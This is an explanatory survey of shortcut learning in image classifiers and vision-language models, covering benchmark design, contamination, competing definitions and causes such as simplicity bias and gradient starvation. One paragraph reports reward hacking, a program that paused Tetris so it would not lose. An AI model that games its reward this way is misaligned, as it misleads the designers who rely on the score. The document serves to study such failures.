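# Shortcut learning in machine learning, and how its diagnoses are used to test large vision-language models

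## How image classifiers and vision-language models are trained and tested

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning system scores well on a test by using a rule that doesn't require the ability the test's designers meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) set out the general idea and took many of its examples from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers now apply the idea to large vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. They worry that these models may reply correctly while making little or no use of the picture. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of how these systems are built and tested.

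### Learning from labelled photographs

The standard way to train a program to distinguish cats from dogs is supervised learning, which starts with a few thousand photographs and a correct label for each. A neural network takes in the pixel values of a photograph. Each of its layers multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs probabilities for "cat" and "dog". The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

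Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer was. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a single photograph it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. At $p = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, at $p = 0.5$ it is about 0.7, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss $L$, and the training program moves the weight a little that way:

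$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many passes through the photographs, the loss is low and the model labels most of them correctly. The loss formula contains only the label and the probability, with no term for which features of the photograph should matter.

A large enough network can reach a low loss by memorising its training photographs, which is useless for new ones. To check for this, practitioners randomly split their collection into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which it doesn't see until training is over. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted.

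### Same-distribution and shifted tests

The random split catches memorisation, but the training and test photographs still share the same patterns because they come from the same sources. If most of the cats in the training photographs sit on sofas, most of those in the test photographs will too. A test on new examples drawn in the same way as the training data is a same-distribution test, usually called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test in the literature.

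To demonstrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). Accuracy on images from the same distribution as the training set therefore can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

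A shifted test, also called an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, can expose shortcuts because its data differ systematically from the training data. A classifier that relies on location fails when the stars and moons are moved, and one that relies on pixel count fails when their size varies. Researchers have built many such tests for photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to standard test pictures, and PACS tests a classifier on a style of picture absent from its training, such as cartoons.

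Geirhos and colleagues write that a useful test should have a clear shift from the training data, have well-defined correct answers, and be hard for most current models. The second condition rules out testing a photograph classifier on white noise. The third is more about whether a test is worth a researcher's time than whether it is valid, and it means that shifted tests go out of date as models improve. A poor score doesn't always mean that a classifier relied on a shortcut. It may fail on a heavily blurred photograph because the picture contains less information than a sharp one. Comparing its scores with people's scores on the same pictures helps to show whether a shortcut or missing information caused the failure.

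### The parts of a large vision-language model

A large vision-language model is a language model joined to an image-processing component. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which has three parts.

1. An image encoder divides the picture $x$ into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. The result is $V = E(x)$, one vector per patch.
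2. A connector, also called a projector, adapter or merger, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words: $Z = P(V)$. It is a small network.
3. The language model receives these converted vectors followed by the question $q$. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vector for each. The picture's vectors enter the same sequence exactly as if they were tokens.
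4. From the whole sequence the language model computes a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer $a$ is complete.

In symbols, $p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$, where $f$ is the language model, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the sequence of token vectors for the question, and $[Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)]$ is $Z$ followed by those vectors. The parts differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues connected an encoder with about 400 million weights to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion, through a connector with 50 million. The language model has more than 99.9% of the combined system's weights.

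Other designs add to this plan. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models in which the connector merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into a single vector, and extra connectors feed intermediate results from the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. These models still turn the picture into vectors, place the vectors in the token sequence, and then generate text.

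Later arguments depend mostly on what each part learned before the parts were joined. The language model had trained on a vast body of text by predicting the next token, so it could already state the capital of Nebraska or the usual height of a refrigerator. The encoder had usually trained on pictures with captions, while the connector typically had no earlier training. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder first trained like CLIP, an earlier system that learned to match each picture to its own caption rather than to the captions of other pictures.

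Developers then train the parts together, often in two stages. As *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the first stage adjusts only the connector, and the second adjusts both the connector and the language model. Qwen3-VL's training was longer, with about 67 billion tokens for the connector alone and then roughly two trillion for all the parts together, including many questions and answers about images. In the usual two-stage scheme, the loss depends only on the output text, so giving the correct word a higher probability lowers the loss by the same amount whether that probability came from the image's vectors or from the preceding words.

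The description of three separately trained parts fits older systems better than the newest ones. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) notes that recent models increasingly take in images while the base model is still training, and that one of them, Kimi K3, trains its image encoder from scratch. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the full form of this approach, "native" multimodal pre-training, in which a single model learns from mixed images and text from the beginning. The language part of such a model is never complete before the model sees images. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because text remains the main source of what these models know. The native approach still computes its loss only on text tokens, and multimodal data made up just 10% to 15% of the tokens in the early stages of training Youtu-VL 2.0.

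### Questions about pictures, and how to score the answers

The most common way to test a vision-language model is visual question answering, in which testers show the model a picture, ask a question about it, and check the answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the general task in *VQA* and collected more than 760,000 questions for it, most of them about 204,721 ordinary photographs. They asked workers to write questions that would stump an imagined smart robot but that any person looking at the scene could answer easily. They also told workers that the questions must require the image to answer.

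Free-form answers are awkward to mark, since "white" and "off-white" may both be right. Agrawal and colleagues gathered ten human answers to each question and gave a system's answer the score

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so that agreement with three people earned full marks. They also offered a multiple-choice version with 18 options. Its wrong options included guesses from people who had not seen the picture and the most popular answers in the whole dataset.

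Multiple choice has since become the usual format, generally with four options. In a prominent example, *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) assembled a benchmark (a standard, shared test) from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. It has about 11,500 questions in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, maps, paintings and chemical structures, and 94% are multiple-choice.

A benchmark score needs to be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would earn. With four equally likely options, chance level is 25%, so a model that scores 30% has done little better than guessing. On real benchmarks, chance level differs somewhat from this figure because the number of options varies. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extended a set of MMMU questions from four options to as many as ten, which lowered the score for random choice from 24.9% to 12.8%. Always picking the most frequent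 option can beat random choice, still without using the question. On MMMU's validation set, it scores 26.8%, compared with 22.1% for random choice. On the open-ended VQA questions, a program that answered "yes" to everything scored 29.66% overall and 70.81% on the yes-or-no questions.

The models in the 2015 VQA experiments learned from VQA's own training questions, just as the cat-and-dog classifier learns from its own half of the photographs. Large vision-language models are mostly tested zero-shot, which means they answer a benchmark's questions without any training on that benchmark and without worked examples in the prompt. Yue and colleagues tested models on MMMU this way. Zero-shot testing is often the only option because most benchmarks for these models include only test questions, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

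Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It restores something close to the older arrangement, in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, for VSI-Bench, a benchmark about the layout of indoor scenes whose questions are largely generated from templates. They used the same templates to produce 10,000 new questions about other scenes and trained the model on those. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. The two scores measure different abilities, even though the questions are identical, because VSI-Bench had become close to a same-distribution test for the fine-tuned model.

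### One question, and how to answer it without looking

One MMMU item pairs a political cartoon with a question that identifies the standing figure as the Grange and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Test-takers are presumably meant to study the cartoon, but Yue and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B, a language model with no image input, picked the farmers. It could have reached that answer in several ways, and so could a vision-language model given the cartoon.

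- It could know the answer. The Grange was a nineteenth-century farmers' organisation, and the text names it. Llama's written explanation recited this piece of history.
- It could find the answer in the wording. "Grange" is an old word for a farm, which is enough for somebody who has never heard of the organisation. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives a purer case from another benchmark, a question that asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle".
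- It could work from the options. Another MMMU item asks for the five labelled stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, and only one option lists them in the textbook order. In an older experiment recounted in *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a system that received only the candidate answers, with neither question nor image, rivalled baselines that used both.
- It could exploit the habits of the benchmark. This is of little help with a one-off history question, but templates produce strong habits. According to Brown and colleagues, more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In the depth questions of another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the nearer object in 60 cases out of 64.
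- It could be lucky, one time in four.

People can also answer some visual questions without seeing the picture. On Agrawal and colleagues' questions, they were right 40.81% of the time without the picture and 83.30% of the time with it.

A model may also answer correctly because the item was in its training data, and this is the hardest possibility to check. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is difficult to avoid when that data includes much of the public web. Yue and colleagues tried to limit it by telling their question collectors to prefer items whose answers weren't immediately available, such as those with an answer key at the back of the book. This makes a question and its answer less likely to appear side by side in a training text, but it doesn't protect the benchmark once copies circulate.

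Because developers seldom publish their training data, outsiders mostly have to infer contamination from scores. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* proposes testing a vision-language model without images and subtracting the score of its original language model, as it was before any training on images. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its original language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. The paper interprets the 17.9-point gap as a sign that test items had leaked into the image-and-text training data.

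The same paper's tables suggest that a good part of the gap arises because language models sometimes refuse to answer a question about a picture they haven't received, or answer in a form that the marking program can't read. Putting two worked examples in the prompt to reduce these problems raised Mixtral's score on MMMU to 35.1%, which removes about half of the gap. The remaining 8.5 points could equally come from leaked items or from training on other exam questions of the same kind, which would be ordinary learning.

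## What a shortcut is, and what it is not

The network that sorted stars from moons by location had learned a rule that worked, but not the one its trainers intended. A decision rule is any way of assigning an answer to each input. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by placing such rules within four nested sets.

1. The largest set contains all possible rules. Most are useless even on the training data. Answering "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel is one of these, since moons contain white pixels too.
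2. Some rules fit the training data. They include memorising each training picture.
3. Some of those also pass a same-distribution test. Sorting by shape, by location and by pixel count all get this far.
4. The intended solution also keeps working when the data shift. For stars and moons, that is sorting by shape.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third set but not the fourth.

Nothing in the training images favoured shape. Three of the same researchers point out in *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the paper in The Gradient, that there was therefore no reason to expect the network to pick the rule people would pick. However, a network's design can determine which rule it learns. The network in the experiment had separate weights for every pixel, which made position easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all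 over the image, would have blocked the location shortcut.

A shortcut requires both an opportunity, meaning a regularity in the data that lets the wrong rule succeed, and a model that combines the available features badly. Photographs of cows mostly show grass, which is the opportunity. A model can still recognise a cow on a beach if it treats grass as one clue among several, but not if grass alone determines its answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that miss cows in unexpected places and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on just one predictive pixel.

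### Where the idea came from

Psychologists encountered the problem long before computer scientists did. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Examination showed that he was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face. Many machine-learning papers still call shortcut learning "Clever Hans behaviour".

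Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about rats in an Oxford laboratory that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story is an anecdote from a personal communication in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, rather than a published experiment.

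Education researchers have a similar concept, surface learning. A student who has memorized a history book may do better on a multiple-choice question about the number of Hannibal's elephants than a classmate who understands the period. Essay questions tend to show the difference. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros had written about "dataset bias" by 2011.

The best-known story of a shortcut in machine learning is probably the least reliable. In the usual version, a neural network seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs, until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had different weather or light from those without. Geirhos and colleagues call the story a legend, citing an essay by Gwern Branwen with "urban legend" in its title. The story illustrates the idea well enough, but it isn't evidence that it happened.

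### Rival definitions

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists several and adds its own. Four definitions are worth comparing.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by failure under shift: the rule passes a same-distribution test and fails a shifted one.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut by the use of an unintended feature. Someone first decides which input features are relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between another feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation, whether or not it fails at anything.

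A third approach defines a shortcut causally, as the use of a spurious correlation, which in statistics means one that arises by coincidence or from a common cause. Li and colleagues attribute this definition to Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, but that paper also counts some features that are causes or effects of the outcome. Its example is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays and picks up the watermark of a hospital with many COVID patients. In the paper's causal diagram, infection affects which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. The watermark is therefore an effect of the disease, just as cloudy patches on the lungs are. It is a shortcut feature because its link to the disease disappears in other hospitals, while the link between infection and cloudy lungs remains.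 Bellamy and colleagues even allow for a shortcut feature that causes the outcome in the training setting, provided that it doesn't do so where people later use the model.

The fourth definition is the most formal. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part $z_{\text{core}}$ and a spurious part $z_{\text{spurious}}$. With $y$ for the right answer and $\perp$ for statistical independence, the two parts must satisfy

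$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Spurious features give information about the answer beyond what the core features give, but only during training. Shortcut learning means relying on these spurious features.

These definitions often agree, but three simple cases are enough to separate them.

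| Case | Fails under a plausible shift | Unintended feature | Non-causal correlation | Conditional-independence definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of stars and moons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moonlight as a predictor of tides | No | Depends on the task | Yes | No |
| Hospital watermark on X-rays | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The moonlight case comes from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024). The phase of the moon determines both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. Yet it reflects a stable fact of nature, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

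The conditional-independence definition excludes the standard example of a shortcut, the stars and moons. An object's shape determines whether it is a star, so once the shape is known, its location adds no information, even in training, and the definition's first condition fails. The definition better suits tasks such as diagnosis, where the core features leave some uncertainty that another feature can reduce.

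There is also evidence that non-causal features can be reliable. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied 16 prediction tasks that used tabular data about people, on topics such as health, income and voting. For each task, they picked out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking, but not high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. They trained models on one population and tested them on another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate on the new population than models that used only the causal ones. Adding features that were effects of the outcome also helped. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory that causal features are safest under arbitrarily large changes. But their simulations suggest that the change has to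 be strong for causal features to do better, and the changes between these real populations evidently weren't strong enough.

Failure under shift isn't enough to show that a model uses a shortcut either, because a shifted test usually changes more than one thing. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models trained for this task often conclude that the second sentence follows if it repeats the words of the first. Joshi and colleagues tested models on pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence doesn't follow. A model called RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of one set of such pairs and 93.6% of another. The harder set required an understanding of constructions, such as the passive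 voice, that were rare in the training data. Some of the errors that look like reliance on repeated words could therefore come from unfamiliarity with these constructions.

Li and colleagues define shortcuts too broadly. They call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model relies on it more in error, which they measure with pairs of inputs that agree on one of the two features and differ on the other. They prove that if a task has a core feature, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature relative to that core feature. By this definition, nearly every imperfect model is a shortcut learner, including one that fails only on photographs too blurred for anyone to read.

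The most useful definition combines the first two. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the usual test without the ability its designers meant to measure, and that fails when conditions change. This excludes unfamiliar grammar and blurred photographs, which don't meet the first condition, and predicting tides by moonlight, which doesn't meet the second.

### Shortcuts and their neighbours

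Several other failures resemble shortcuts. Overfitting is the easiest to distinguish because an overfitted model does poorly on new data from the training distribution. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on such data, so the shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time.

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a property of a model. Grass and cows can be correlated in a dataset even if a given model doesn't use that correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this distinction clearly, but much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably.

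Confounding is one source of spurious correlations. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together although neither causes the other. In a standard benchmark, models sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A bird's characteristics determine both its category and where it lives, so water in the background predicts "waterbird". Some machine-learning papers call the background itself a "confounder", but in the causal sense the bird's characteristics are the confounder. The correlation between water and waterbirds exists in the world, but other spurious correlations come from how the data was collected. For example, if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict "waterbird".

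Contamination and shortcuts can both raise a score, but contamination is closer to overfitting. A model that has memorized the answers to particular test items will do well on those items but gain little on new ones from the same source. A shortcut such as "the answer to counting questions is usually two" would also help on the new items.

A hallucination is a wrong output in which a model states something its input doesn't support, whereas a shortcut is a way of reaching outputs, most of which are right on ordinary tests. A shortcut can cause a hallucination when it fails. The sheep on the empty hillside were a hallucination in this sense, and reliance on background was the likely cause. Hallucinations can also have other causes.

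Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for its actions. The system hacks the reward when it collects it without doing what its designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a form of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. That failure was easier to detect than the one in the network that sorted by location, because anybody watching the program could have seen at once that it wasn't playing. The network gave correct answers throughout training, and its shortcut showed only when the images changed.

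### Grass, texture and invisible patterns

Grass is evidence for a cow, and using it becomes a shortcut when it takes the place of looking at the animal. If 90% of cow photographs and 10% of camel photographs show grass, seeing grass should multiply the odds of "cow" against "camel" by nine, and a person who can't see a distant animal clearly is right to take this into account. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their expected surroundings. But people's answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing, because a clear view of the animal is stronger evidence than the field around it.

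Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be relevant and the shape of the feet would be spurious.

Texture is a harder case, because an animal's skin is part of the animal. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list texture with background and secondary objects among the "nonessential" features of an image. This seems too sweeping, since a program for identifying fabrics should use texture. Geirhos and colleagues give a better account, accepting that texture is an important attribute of an object but criticizing models that define objects by texture alone, such as classifiers that label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. They also point out that the goal isn't always for a model to use the same rule as people. In medicine, the aim may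 be to do better than a human expert, which could mean using features that experts overlook.

Some predictive features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*, which Geirhos and colleagues cite, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that the alteration works because it changes faint patterns that are highly predictive in ordinary photographs and that the network has learned to use. The network isn't making a mistake about the data, since these patterns do go with the labels.

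Whether such patterns count as shortcuts depends on the conditions we care about. They may keep working indefinitely if nobody tampers with the pictures, but they fail immediately if an attacker can alter them. A person would still recognise the object after the attack, which is a good reason to call the patterns shortcuts when testing whether a network recognises objects the way people do. It is a weaker reason when the only aim is to label untouched photographs.

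### Who decides what was intended?

All these verdicts depend on what somebody wanted the model to do. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and Bell and Wang treat this as an objection. They examined 287 machine-learning papers about spurious correlations to find out why researchers considered the correlations a problem. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation doesn't generalise to new data. In 36% it was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it does harm, and in 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is what "spurious" means in statistics.

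Bell and Wang also argue that appealing to generalisation still leaves researchers with a choice. No rule works on every conceivable dataset, so if a feature had to be reliable everywhere, all features would be spurious. Researchers must therefore choose which changes in the data a feature should withstand, and they rarely say which ones they have chosen. For example, a classifier of street scenes might work on photographs from another city but fail on those from another continent.

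The objection is correct that someone must choose the ability and the change in conditions, but this doesn't make the concept arbitrary. Once both are named, experiments can settle whether a model relies on a shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues accept that a watermark is a shortcut feature relative to a stated set of hospitals, and that identifying it takes expert knowledge of how those hospitals differ.

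In some tasks, whether a model relies on a shortcut is hardly a matter of opinion. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the numerical scores without changing their order can't affect how they perform. The predictions should therefore be just as good after stretching. But one model's $R^2$, the usual measure of how much of the variation its predictions explain, fell from 0.85 on the original problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones, because the model was relying on information that the algorithms never use. A second model, restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged, scored 0.45 on both.

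Cases involving photographs and language are never this clear-cut. A finding about them is only as clear as its description of the ability and the change, and the claim "this model uses shortcuts" is incomplete without both.

### Can a single word be legitimate evidence?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a way to avoid judging features one at a time. They argue that in tasks that require an understanding of language, every correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually favourable, but the word can also appear after "not", or sarcastically. Anyone who knows English works out the meaning from the way the words combine. A dataset that tests this ability should therefore satisfy

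$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of possible labels}}$$

for each word $x_i$ and label $y$, so that no word gives anything away by itself. Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a competency problem.

Real datasets don't come close, and a simple model explains why. Suppose that reviews containing "amazing" are equally often positive and negative, but the person collecting them throws out a negative one with probability $r$ and draws again. All the positive reviews stay, along with a fraction $1 - r$ of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" becomes

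$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r},$$

which is 50% without bias and 67% at $r = 0.5$. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate settle more firmly on the biased figure.

Gardner and colleagues looked for such bias in SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference with three possible labels. For a very large number of words, the share of examples with a given label differed from the expected one third by more than chance would explain. The researchers then gave a model trained on SNLI only a single word as input. Its probability for "entailment" (the label for a sentence that follows from another) was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for words strongly linked to that label than for words weakly linked to it. This is good evidence that models learn even slight regularities, but it doesn't show that learning them is always wrong.

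Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the proposal puts very different words in the same category. Suppose that the reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it's hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Only "pizza" looks like a shortcut in the ordinary sense, yet the two words can't be told apart by their correlations with the label, which are the same. Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. In his toy language, if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither the adjectives nor the negations are correlated with the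 label, yet changing either can reverse the verdict.

Joshi and colleagues make a related distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's correct label would change if the word were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model needs to use it along with other words. Researchers have called both kinds of word "spurious features". When Joshi and colleagues removed the information about words like "not" from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

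In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against balancing datasets until no word predicts the label, the remedy that the proposal seems to recommend. They can be understood through a training set of four examples, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced. A model can still memorise the four pairs and misclassify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing to learn from in so small a dataset. Balancing every combination of words would do the same to any dataset.

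Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that many of these correlations are knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Either may be false in a given case, but a reader without further information should assume both, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data couldn't do so.

Gardner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that a system built to sort film reviews should use the word "amazing", but they want to exclude such words when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion. Read this way, their proposal is a sound rule for designing tests. If a test is meant to measure the ability to combine words, no single word should reveal the answer. But the proposal is too broad as a definition of a shortcut, because it would count a reader's knowledge of what "amazing" usually means as one.

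## Why neural networks learn shortcuts

Sometimes a network learns a shortcut because it improves predictions on the training data. If the intended feature is noisy and the background gives extra information about the label, the most accurate rule for those data uses both. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

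Shortcuts are harder to explain when the intended feature is enough to predict every label. For example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, so a rule that ignored the background could fit all the training photographs. Networks trained on such photographs still rely on the background, so the reason must lie in how training selects one of the many rules that fit.

### Simplicity bias

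One explanation is that training tends to find simple rules. Researchers call this simplicity bias and usually consider it a strength, because it would explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data often do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong the bias can be. They defined a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate two classes. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

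In one experiment, researchers trained networks on examples with one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which perfectly predicted the label. To see which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features at once didn't change performance. The networks still relied on the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

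Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without digits, so the photographs weren't too hard for these networks.

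Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, while the complex features were always right. Networks trained on both used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data from the same distribution. When Shah and colleagues trained the same kinds of networks without the simple feature, they scored 100%. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, didn't solve the problem on these datasets, and neither did training on adversarial examples.

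All this evidence comes from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers used such data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. Morwani and colleagues provide one and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. It is still a hypothesis that backgrounds are simple and animals complex in this technical sense.

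### Gradient starvation

A bias towards simple rules could explain what a network learns first, but not why it often fails to learn the better rule later. Gradient starvation is a proposed reason. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the strength of an example's push on the network's output is $1 - p$, where $p$ is again the probability of the correct label. The push falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once one feature makes the network confident about most examples, the network learns little else from them.

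The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features differ in strength and the network's learning of one affects its learning of the other. They illustrate it with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so learning chess would not improve its results there.

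Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network to sort celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset by hair colour. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so gender was a useful shortcut. The network classified 94.61% of test photographs correctly, but only 40.35% of those in the group where it did worst. They then added a penalty on large output scores, which limits the network's confidence and keeps the gradients from fading. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.24%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.64%.

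Their experiment with coloured digits is less clear evidence of starvation. The network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two training sets but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test set, and the penalty raised the test score to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could score at most 75%. Colour was the better predictor in training, so a network could have learned to rely on it even without starvation.

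The penalised network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, the two networks followed colour equally closely, and both scored 9.4%. But the penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

### Predictive features and available features

Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They tested the two separately by generating examples from two hidden numbers. The core number indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut number did so less often. They multiplied each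 number by a chosen scale and spread it over 100 inputs.

They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the shortcut's scale was 64 times the core's, networks relied on the shortcut too much, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but adding one hidden layer with a non-linear function was enough to produce it. A mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks finds the same difference between linear and non-linear models. In the non-linear case, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity, so a large scale can make up for poor predictivity.

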